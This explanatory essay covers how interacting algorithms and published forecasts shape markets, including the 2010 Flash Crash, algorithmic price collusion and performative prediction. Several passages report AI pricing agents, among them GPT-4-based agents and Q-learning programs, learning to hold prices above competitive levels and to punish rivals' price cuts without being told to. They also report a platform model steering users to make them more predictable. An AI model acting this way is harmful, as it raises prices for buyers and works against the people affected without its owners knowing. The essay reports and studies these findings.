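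Concentration among providers is easier to measure than similarity between decisions. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, the three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the AI model providers. These figures show how many firms the same breakdown might affect, but not how many would make the same trade, since one bank may use a model to summarise contracts while another uses it to choose shares.

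### Can users of the same model stay apart?

Firms that share a model may still act differently, because they give it different data, instructions and goals. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, 2025) gives some support for this. It reports an experiment in which language models played a trading game that economists had used to study herding in people. The models relied mostly on their own private information and copied earlier traders less than people had. However, models explicitly told to maximise profit could be led to herd when herding was profitable.

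Not copying others protects a market only if participants start with different information. Ten agents that read the same news and interpret it the same way will make the same trade even if none looks at what the others do. The quant funds of 2007 had their own staff and code and strong reasons to be different, but still ended up with overlapping positions.

Participants with different goals can still push a price in the same direction. Suppose a seller of garlic presses and a cook who wants one both consult the same model, which predicts that prices will fall in January. The seller cuts its price to clear its stock before then, and the cook puts off buying. Their goals are opposed, but both actions push the price down now. In other cases, participants with different goals do push prices in different directions. A pension fund that has to keep 60% of its money in shares will buy after a fall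 in share prices, whatever model its managers consult.

Even when differences in data and goals account for nearly everything users do, a small shared influence can matter in aggregate. If a shared model explains only 5% of the variation in each seller's decisions, two sellers who compare their decisions will hardly notice it. But by the averaging formula, the model accounts for nearly all the variation in the average of 10,000 sellers' decisions.

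## What trends arise when algorithms respond to one another?

Programs can produce a trend that none of their owners planned, even if the owners use different models and hold different positions. This can happen whenever one program's output is another's input.

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a book on how flies develop. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, according to Eisen's account, quoted in Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. Both sellers of the new copies were well established, with over 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings in the previous year.

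Eisen followed the two prices and worked out the rules behind them, which The Register (2011) quotes. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

Each rule is sensible alone, but together they multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every full round. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered it, so it needed a margin. Bordeebook's price rose from about $2.2 million when Eisen first looked to $23,698,655.93 ten rounds later. At that rate, a price of $50 would have taken about 55 days to reach the same level.

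The trend depended on both rules together. The table shows what profnath's rule would do against three different rivals.

| Rival's rule | Effect of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the price fixed | None after the first cut | Profnath stays 0.17% cheaper |
| 0.9983 times profnath's price | Prices fall 0.34% | Prices halve in about 200 rounds |
| 1.270589 times profnath's price | Prices rise 26.8% | Prices rise tenfold in about ten rounds |

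Profnath could therefore know its own rule perfectly and still not know whether the price would rise or fall. The trend also depends on the form of the rules. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that sellers can keep their prices a fixed amount, such as $1, below their rivals'. If profnath had subtracted $1 and bordeebook had added $10, the price would have risen by $9 a round, or only $495 in 55 days.

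Eisen needed no private information to see this. The ratios between the prices were so exact, day after day, that he could infer the pricing rules from them, which is seldom possible. Either seller could have noticed this too, but apparently neither was looking. A maximum price, which Amazon's repricing tool offers, would have ended the spiral early. Buyers could still get a used copy for $35.54, so this trend did little harm.

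### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved thousands of participants and was over before anyone could work out what was happening. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) names the seller as Waddell & Reed.

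The staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later reported that the company's selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the selling took.

This rule treats high volume as a sign that the market can absorb more. On the three previous days, traders exchanged an average of about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed over two hours to finish. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts among themselves, and the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, roughly five times as many per minute.

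*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) groups the 15,422 accounts that traded E-minis that day by their trading behavior. Sixteen belonged to high-frequency traders, which buy and sell very often but hold little at any time. Their combined holdings rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, so they could not keep much of what the program was selling. They soon resold what they bought, often to each other.

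According to regulators' figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 pm, the worst moment of the crash, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, that volume would require the sale of another 2,400 contracts, 12 times these traders' net purchases.

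By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% in the next 23. Some shares moved far more. Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 about a minute later, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000.

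In the published version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange showed all E-mini traders the orders within ten price steps of the last trade, and the price and size of every completed trade. It did not show who was trading, so a trader who saw heavy selling could not tell whether it came from one seller with 40,000 contracts left to sell or from hundreds who had nearly finished. The mutual fund company knew how much it still had to sell, but its program could not distinguish buyers who would keep their contracts from traders who would resell them within seconds.

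Even the high-frequency traders' own conduct looked fairly normal. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with a regression for each second $t$, where $y_t$ is these traders' combined holdings, $\Delta y_t$ is the change in holdings and $\Delta p_t$ is the change in price:

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \varphi\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \delta\,y_{t-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{20}\beta_i\,\frac{\Delta p_{t-i}}{0.25} + \varepsilon_t$$

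Dividing price changes by 0.25 expresses them in the smallest steps the exchange allows. On the three days before the crash, $\delta$ was −0.005, so these traders reduced their holdings by about 0.5% every second. The coefficient $\beta_0$ was 32, so they bought 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than when it stayed the same. When every coefficient was allowed to take a different value while prices were collapsing, all but one of the differences were statistically insignificant.

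A supervisor watching only these 16 accounts would therefore have found little sign of a crash. But trading that is harmless on most days can do damage when too few other buyers are left. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Shortly before the pause, these traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

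### Why is the cause of the crash still disputed?

The regulators published a preliminary report after twelve days, according to a statement by the SEC (2010). CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*, which gave the full findings on the 13-minute fall, followed on 30 September, nearly five months after the event. The regulators blamed the mutual fund company's program, combined with traders' existing worries about European debt. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry were not convinced, and Fortune (2016) notes that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange contested the findings.

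In 2015, American authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing, so that other traders would expect prices to fall. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on the day of the crash, his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and the orders made up 20% to 29% of all the E-minis on offer. Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. However, he cancelled these orders at 2:40 pm, about two minutes before the steepest fall began.

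Aldrich and colleagues doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They examined E-mini orders to the millisecond, including those that never led to a trade, and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relation to later price movements. They also found the regulators' first explanation consistent with the data. But they concede that other programs may have been watching those distant orders and that some traders may have left the market because of what the programs did, and nobody can now rule that out.

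They found another possible cause. From about the time the crash began, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and prices began to recover. Traders may have withdrawn because the figures on their screens no longer made sense, and come back once the labels showed that the reports were late. Or the heavy trading may simply have overloaded the reporting system. The five-second pause came at nearly the same time as the labels, so it is hard to tell which helped prices recover.

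Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen link the crash to a breakdown in trading between exchanges. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that prices of the same shares on different exchanges had drifted apart before the crash, and that the first shares affected were the first to crash. Normally, traders buy a share where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which lets a seller on one exchange reach buyers on all of them. When this trading breaks down, a large seller has to find all its buyers on its own exchange. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the breakdown cost the mutual fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, so they see it as a victim of the crash. Yueshen adds that "we still don't understand the true cause".

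More data might not settle the matter. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the large sale or without Sarao, and researchers don't have the trading programs' code. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identified each account, and the CFTC closed academic access to such data after their first results came out. They expected no other researchers would ever be able to verify their findings.

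Researchers know what happened to the E-mini millisecond by millisecond during the Flash Crash, but they disagree about why. Hayek expected nearly the reverse, that observers of a complex system would understand the general pattern and miss the particulars.

### How programs can learn to keep prices high

The programs that set the book price followed rules that people had chosen, but a learning program finds its own rule by trial and error. Its owner may never know what the rule is. Economists and competition authorities worry that such programs could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea of algorithmic collusion emerged around 2015 and attracted much more attention after an experiment published in 2020.

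*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes that experiment, in which two simulated firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If the products are garlic presses and the unit is a pound, the paper's demand formula implies a price of about £1.47 under ordinary competition. A single owner of both firms would charge about £1.92.

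Each firm's program chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The only past prices it stores are the two from the previous round. With 225 possible pairs of prices and 15 possible responses to each, the program keeps a table of 3,375 numbers. Each number, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price $a$ after the pair of prices $s$.

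After each round, the program updates one number in the table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just made, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, and $\alpha$ determines how far the new result moves the old estimate. A pound of profit in the next round counts for $\delta$, or 95p, now. This method, called Q-learning, is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The programs choose prices at random at first, but over time they increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate. They start with no knowledge of the market, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

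Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by how much of the possible extra profit the firms earned:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ is the monopoly profit. $\Delta$ is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. Across all the learning settings they tried, the average was between 0.7 and 0.9. In the garlic-press version, each firm would earn about 22p per potential customer under competition and 34p under monopoly. If $\Delta$ is 0.85, each earns about 32p, with both charging about £1.77.

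The threat of retaliation can explain why neither program undercuts the other. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and each earns a profit of 34p. A firm that cut its price to £1.66 would earn 41p if its rival did nothing. But if the rival then lowered its price enough to push both firms' profits down to 22p for just one round, the first firm would gain 7p and then lose 12p. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs had learned to do something like this. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

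To check that such punishment was the reason for the high prices, the researchers tested programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish anyone, and programs that ignore future profits, which punishment can't deter. In both cases, prices fell to near the competitive level. With three or four firms instead of two, the programs still colluded substantially, though less.

The main weakness of the experiment is how long the programs took to learn. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 24 years for a seller that changed its price every 15 minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this and note that prices started to rise much earlier.

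A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to the market. It also points to how little evidence exists that firms use Q-learning to set prices. Small changes to the method can also prevent collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they experimented enough. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes another study, in which programs priced competitively if they also calculated what they would have earned at other prices.

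Language models weaken the objection about speed because they start with a lot of information about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small differences in the wording of the instructions greatly affected prices. A seller might include a phrase about protecting long-run profits because it sounds prudent, without realising that the phrase makes its agent less likely to start a price war.

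### High prices without threats

Programs can also reach high prices by making a mistake that neither owner can see. Suppose two sellers offer garlic presses that cost £2 to make, and each sells $100 - 10p + 5r$ presses a week, where $p$ is its own price in pounds and $r$ is its rival's. Both would charge £8 if they competed and £11 if they formed a cartel.

Now suppose each seller's software estimates sales from that seller's own price alone. The two prices have tended to move together because both sellers buy the same steel. Whenever a seller raised its price by £1, it lost 10 sales because of its own increase and gained 5 because of its rival's. The software therefore estimates that a £1 increase reduces sales by only 5, and recommends a price of £11.

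At £11, each seller sells 45 presses, exactly as the software predicted, and makes a profit of £405 a week. If one seller alone cut its price to £9, it would sell 65 presses and make £455. But its software predicts only 55 sales and a profit of £385, so it never recommends the cut. The seller could not detect this error from the records it would use to check the software.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which simple pricing software produces high prices in this general way, without punishing rivals. The firms do not have to run their programs in exact synchrony. Because this software is much simpler than a program that learns to retaliate, the criticism that Q-learning experiments are unrealistic does not apply to it.

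*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. One firm uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does at least as well as any single fixed price would have done against the same rival prices. The other firm maximises its own revenue against that algorithm. Prices end up close to the monopoly level, though neither firm's program contains a threat.

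Economists disagree about whether to call high prices set by interacting algorithms collusion. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for schemes that reward high prices and punish low ones, partly because programs that make mistakes might not last long in a market. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* uses it for any price above the competitive level. The choice of definition doesn't change what buyers pay, but it affects what investigators should look for. *Learning to Charge More* warns that a test for punishment can miss high prices that arise without it.

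### What buyers, sellers and regulators see

Suppose two programs have learned to charge £1.77 for garlic presses that would cost £1.47 under competition.

| Participant | What it observes | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Two similar presses at £1.77 | Whether high costs or weak competition explain the price |
| Seller | A healthy profit and its program's past prices | Whether the rival would respond to a price cut, unless it tries one |
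| Regulator | Both prices, plus any costs, code and records it can demand | What the price would have been with different software |

None of them sees the £1.47, because nobody charged it. The regulator is best placed to estimate it, but could not bring a case on high prices alone. As *Learning to Charge More* explains, collusion legally requires an agreement, so high prices set by programs that never communicate are generally legal. The algorithmic pricing cases in American courts so far have involved alleged agreements.

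A regulator with copies of both programs could force one of them to cut its price and see how the other responds, as Calvano and colleagues did. *Learning to Charge More* mentions another proposal, a statistical audit of the data that a pricing algorithm collects, to check whether its behaviour is plausibly non-collusive. Both methods need information that firms do not normally publish.

### Evidence from real petrol stations and shops

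The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as how often they adjusted them.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) gives the estimated rise in profit margins as 9% to 28%. According to *Learning to Charge More*, margins rose only in markets with more than one station. If the software had merely predicted demand better, it should have helped isolated stations too. The 28% figure is for markets with exactly two stations that both adopted the software. Assad and colleagues found no change where only one of the two adopted it.

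A station owner would find it hard to discover that a rival's software also affects the station's margin. The margin rises some time after the owner installs the software, and the obvious explanation is that the software works well. To detect the rival's effect, the owner would need to compare hundreds of markets, as the researchers did.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* also cites an estimate by Brown and MacKay (2023) that pricing algorithms raise prices at large online retailers by about 10%, but cautions that existing data can't show which features of the algorithms or markets cause such increases. It is difficult to tell from prices alone whether the German stations' programs learned to punish price cuts or misjudged demand because prices moved together. There is therefore much better evidence that algorithmic pricing can raise prices in real markets than that real programs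 have learned the strategies seen in Calvano's simulations.

### When AI agents trade and shop

Similar behaviour could appear in financial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that use Q-learning. Each trader knows something about what a share is worth, and the more it trades, the more of this knowledge the price reveals. The traders learned to trade cautiously, which kept their joint profits above the competitive level.

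They did this in two ways. When others did little random trading, a program could detect from the price that a rival had traded too much, and it retaliated. When others did a lot of random trading, the programs became cautious because they shared a bias in how they learned. A program that trades heavily and loses through bad luck lowers its estimate of how profitable heavy trading is and then rarely tries it again, so it never corrects the estimate. If it gains through good luck, it keeps trading heavily and soon corrects the estimate. Programs with this bias all drift towards caution without reacting to each other.

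In both cases the price reflects less of what the traders know. Anyone who relies on market prices to learn about the economy would learn less from them and have no way to notice. No study has yet shown this happening in a real financial market. The Flash Crash happened in a real market, but it came from programs reacting to each other within seconds, and nobody claims they had learned to cooperate.

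Shopping agents can produce another kind of trend. In late 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' AI agents search for businesses and the businesses' agents reply with offers. The customers' agents could get close to the best possible result when the search tool returned ideal matches. But every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

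A garlic-press seller in such a market would see its sales fall and might cut its price, though replying sooner would help much more. If many sellers discovered this, they would compete on speed, and quality could decline without any customer asking for that. This last step is conjecture, because the simulation measured how agents chose among offers and did not follow a market for years. The agents also ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

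## Why can publishing a forecast change the trend it describes?

A forecast can affect people because they read it, whereas pricing programs affect one another through the prices they set. If shops hear that garlic presses will be scarce in December and order early, they help cause the scarcity. A forecast that changes the outcome because participants act on it is a self-affecting forecast. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction.

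Suppose two roads, A and B, lead into a town, and every morning a route app publishes a forecast of the share of drivers who will take road A. Without a published forecast, 60% would take it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private forecasts, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. A private forecast of 60% would be right. But if the app publishes that forecast, some drivers switch to B to avoid the crowd, so fewer than 60% take A.

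Say that when the app announces a share $x$, the share that actually takes road A is $f(x) = 0.9 - 0.8x$. An announcement of 0.6 then leads to 0.42. The next day the app announces 0.42, because that is what happened, and road A now sounds quiet, so 0.564 of the drivers take it. If the app always announces the previous day's result, its forecasts are

$$0.6,\quad 0.42,\quad 0.564,\quad 0.449,\quad 0.541,\ \dots$$

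The forecasts approach 0.5, the only one that comes true when published. Each forecast is on the other side of 0.5 from the one before, and 0.8 times as far away.

Suppose drivers react more strongly, with $f(x) = 1.1 - 1.2x$, where values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. The forecasts are 0.6, 0.38, 0.644, 0.327 and so on, each 1.2 times as far from 0.5 as the one before. From the ninth day on, every driver takes the same road, B one day and A the next.

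A forecast of 0.5 would still come true, but the app never reaches it by repeating yesterday's result. If it instead announced the midpoint between its last forecast and the actual result, its forecasts would go from 0.6 to 0.49 and then to 0.501. So whether the forecasts settle depends on the forecaster's method as well as on how the drivers respond.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a crowd leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation system predicts that a small country road will be faster, but so many drivers follow this prediction that the road is no longer faster.

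### Is there always a forecast that comes true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast published with enough authority would change the economic activity it described and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts published the same year. They proved that at least one possible forecast will come true when published if the outcome stays within fixed limits and doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly.

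For the route app, the proof uses the difference $f(x) - x$ between the result and the forecast. If the app announces 0, the difference can't be negative, because the share of drivers can't be below 0. If it announces 1, the difference can't be positive. If $f$ has no jumps, the difference must therefore be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true.

Some critics have objected that a share of drivers can't vary continuously, because people come in whole numbers. With thousands of drivers, this would make the forecast wrong by only a tiny fraction.

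A more serious difficulty is that the forecaster needs to know $f$. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without the forecaster finding it. Suppose only half the drivers use the route app and the other half still split 60 to 40. Then $f(x)$ becomes $0.75 - 0.4x$, and the correct forecast is about 53.6% instead of 50%. A forecaster who knew exactly how the app's users behaved would still get this wrong without knowing what share of drivers used it.

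There may also be several correct forecasts. Drivers want to avoid each other, but shops choosing a payment system want the one that other shops and their customers use. Suppose that when a respected analyst forecasts that a share $x$ of shops will adopt a new system, a share $3x^2 - 2x^3$ adopts it. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would then all come true. The analyst can't use knowledge of the shops to decide which one to publish, because each would come true if published. Bank runs work the same way, since depositors who believe a forecast of mass withdrawals have a reason to withdraw their own money.

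If the response to a forecast jumps, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose every driver uses the same software, which chooses road A whenever the forecast share of drivers on A is below 50% and road B otherwise. Any forecast below 50% puts everyone on A, and any other forecast puts everyone on B. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that correct public forecasts can also fail to exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

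Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing forecasts partly at random, but the resulting forecasts may be useless. In the example, the app could announce 49% on half the days and 51% on the rest. The forecast and the actual share on road A would both average 50%, but each day's forecast would be off by about half of all drivers. Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

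### Why can a crowd be predictable when its members are not?

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, studied a case in which any forecast that everybody shares proves wrong because people act on it. El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, had Irish music on Thursdays. In Arthur's version, 100 people decide independently each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays home if they expect more. They know only how many came in previous weeks.

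Suppose 100 people each want to go to an event only if it won't be crowded. If a newspaper forecast that 40 people would come and everybody believed it, all 100 would go. If it forecast 80 and everybody believed it, nobody would go. People can therefore be right only if their expectations differ.

Arthur simulated this with several dozen simple forecasting rules and gave each person a random handful of them. Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Suppose 35 people came last week. Someone whose rule predicts the same number again will go. Someone whose rule predicts the mirror image around 50, which is 65, will stay at home, and so will someone whose rule repeats the figure from five weeks ago, if that was 76.

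Attendance changed from week to week, but its average always settled at 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer. Arthur's rough explanation is that if 70% of people followed rules that predicted more than 60, only 30 would turn up. Those rules would then lose credibility, and people would switch to rules that had predicted a lower number. Individuals kept changing their rules, but the proportions stayed about the same, which Arthur compared to a forest that keeps its shape while its trees come and go.

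An observer who knows only the set-up can therefore predict the average attendance but not who will go next Thursday. This is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense. Publishing it would not make it wrong, because a person who expects exactly 60 people has no reason either to go or to stay at home. For the same reason, it doesn't help anyone decide whether to go on Thursday, since they need to know whether 55 or 65 people will come that week.

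Arthur's simulation involved no chance once it had started, so an observer who knew everyone's rules and the attendance record could calculate exactly who would go. But if the observer published the list, people would respond to it, which could make it wrong.

The result also depends on people having different rules. If everyone had the same few rules, they would all follow the same one in any given week, and attendance would be either 0 or 100. Arthur expected that more intelligent forecasting would not change the result much, but in a later simulation, where the rules evolved by variation and selection, attendance showed no tendency to settle down.

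### Why do old relationships fail when policy relies on them?

A forecast can change participants' behaviour even if they never see it, because somebody else may use it to make policy. Robert Lucas made the best-known argument of this kind in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists at the time used large statistical models to predict the effects of untried policies. Inflation and unemployment had tended to move in opposite directions, so according to many of these models, a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

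Lucas objected that such relationships come from people's decisions, which change when policy does. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

Lucas's island model shows how this can happen. While general prices are fairly stable, sellers attribute most unexpected price rises to local causes and produce more. Statistics from this period would therefore show that unexpected inflation raises output.

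If the government treats this as a fixed law and tries to raise output with large, sudden bursts of inflation, sellers will learn to treat surprises mainly as inflation. The original estimate, which was accurate before the government used it, will then no longer hold. With the figures used earlier, if the standard deviation of general surprises rose from 2 points to 20, the same surprise would raise output by less than a tenth as much as before. A steady increase in inflation that everyone expected would not raise output at all.

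Economists widely accept the logic but disagree about how much it explains. Many Keynesian economists doubted that changes in people's behaviour had caused unemployment and inflation to rise together in the 1970s, and looked for other causes.

### What happens when a model learns from its own effects?

Companies usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on newer data. But if the model caused the change, the retrained model will change behaviour again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

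One of their examples is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If it charges high interest to people it considers risky, that makes them more likely to default. Applicants may also change their finances to get a better score. Such changes are not always deceptive. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a pupil's success.

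Let $\theta_t$ stand for the settings of the model now in use, and $D(\theta_t)$ for the data that people produce while it is in use. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the error of a model $\theta$ on a piece of data $z$, then retraining chooses the model with the lowest average error on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single model if

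$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error increases as the model moves away from the best one, and $\beta$ measures how strongly a change in the data or the model affects the slope of the error. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the final model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\gamma/\beta$, retraining may never settle.

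In the simple case of the route app, if error is measured as the squared difference between forecast and result, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 1. The value of $\varepsilon$ was 0.8 for the first group of drivers and 1.2 for the second.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers targets that have a part the model cannot influence, such as a product's intrinsic quality. He proved that retraining with suitable regularisation, which limits how extreme the model can become, converges to the direction of this stable part, however strongly the model influences the rest.

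Even if retraining converges, the final model may not be the most accurate one possible. For example, a video platform might have two kinds of viewer (this adapts a coin-toss example by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues). Without forecasts, 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second would watch a certain video. The platform shows the video more prominently to people it expects to watch it, so each percentage point a forecast is above 50% raises the share who watch by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

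| Forecasts for the two kinds of viewer | Actual results | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

Retraining leads to the forecasts in the first row, which come true exactly. But the platform predicts individual viewers more accurately if it exaggerates its forecasts, because doing so makes the viewers more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A platform that judged its models only by accuracy could therefore push its users apart without anyone intending it.

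At first, there was little evidence for these theories. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data, but they had to assume how borrowers would react.

### How strong are these effects in deployed systems?

Wisconsin used a system from 2012 to 2023 to predict which pupils in grades 6 to 9 would drop out of school. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how the system calculated a risk score from more than 40 facts about each pupil. The state hoped schools would help the pupils at risk, which would make the forecasts wrong. But it gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did.

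A forecast doesn't necessarily change an outcome just because people could act on it. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of data from the state's early warning system, which scores pupils' risk of dropping out. The scores ranked pupils' risk accurately. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

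Search engines have a clearer effect. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who found that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first raised clicks per search by 0.0048, or 21% of the second position's average of 0.0233. If a search engine ranks advertisements by expected clicks, part of the difference in clicks comes from its own ranking. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) introduces a way for outsiders to measure such effects, using a browser extension that randomly rearranges people's search results.

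Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a similar test for forecasts in general in *Actions Have Consequences*. The forecaster gives different predictions to different groups and checks whether their outcomes differ. They found that the test often works, but with too few people it can't distinguish a forecast that changes outcomes from one that doesn't. A search engine, for instance, would need about 17,000 searches in each group to detect the advertising effect reliably. It can easily get that many, but a school with 300 pupils can't run an experiment of that size.

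The effect of publishing a forecast for the whole economy is even harder to test, because there is no second economy to compare it with. The Bank of Italy came fairly close to such a test by giving the inflation rate to a random group of firms. Its experiment showed how firms respond to the figure, but not what would happen to prices if every firm received it.

### Can an announcement do harm?

A forecast may not come true. Morris and Shin showed in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that public information can also make people's decisions worse, even if they understand exactly how unreliable it is.

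Suppose sellers want their prices to follow the true change in costs, but also to stay close to other sellers' prices. Each seller has a private estimate of that change, and all of them see the same public announcement. The announcement helps each seller estimate the change in costs and, because the other sellers have seen it too, predict their prices. Sellers therefore give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

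Let $r$ be the importance of matching others, from 0 to 1, and let the precision of an estimate be one divided by the variance of its error. If the announcement has precision $\alpha$ and each private estimate has precision $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ of the retraining condition), sellers give the announcement a weight of

$$w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-r)\beta}$$

and their private estimates the remaining weight, $1-w$. If they did not care about matching others, $r$ would be 0 and they would weight the two by precision alone.

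The table uses an $r$ of 0.75 and a typical error of 1 percentage point in private estimates. The last column is the average squared distance between a seller's price change and the true change in costs. In the model, only this distance matters for society as a whole, because one seller's gain from matching others is another's loss.

| Typical error of the announcement | Weight sellers give it | Average squared error of prices |
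|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 points | 20% | 1.28 |
| 3 points | 31% | 1.33 |
| 2 points | 50% | 1.25 |
| 1 point | 80% | 0.68 |
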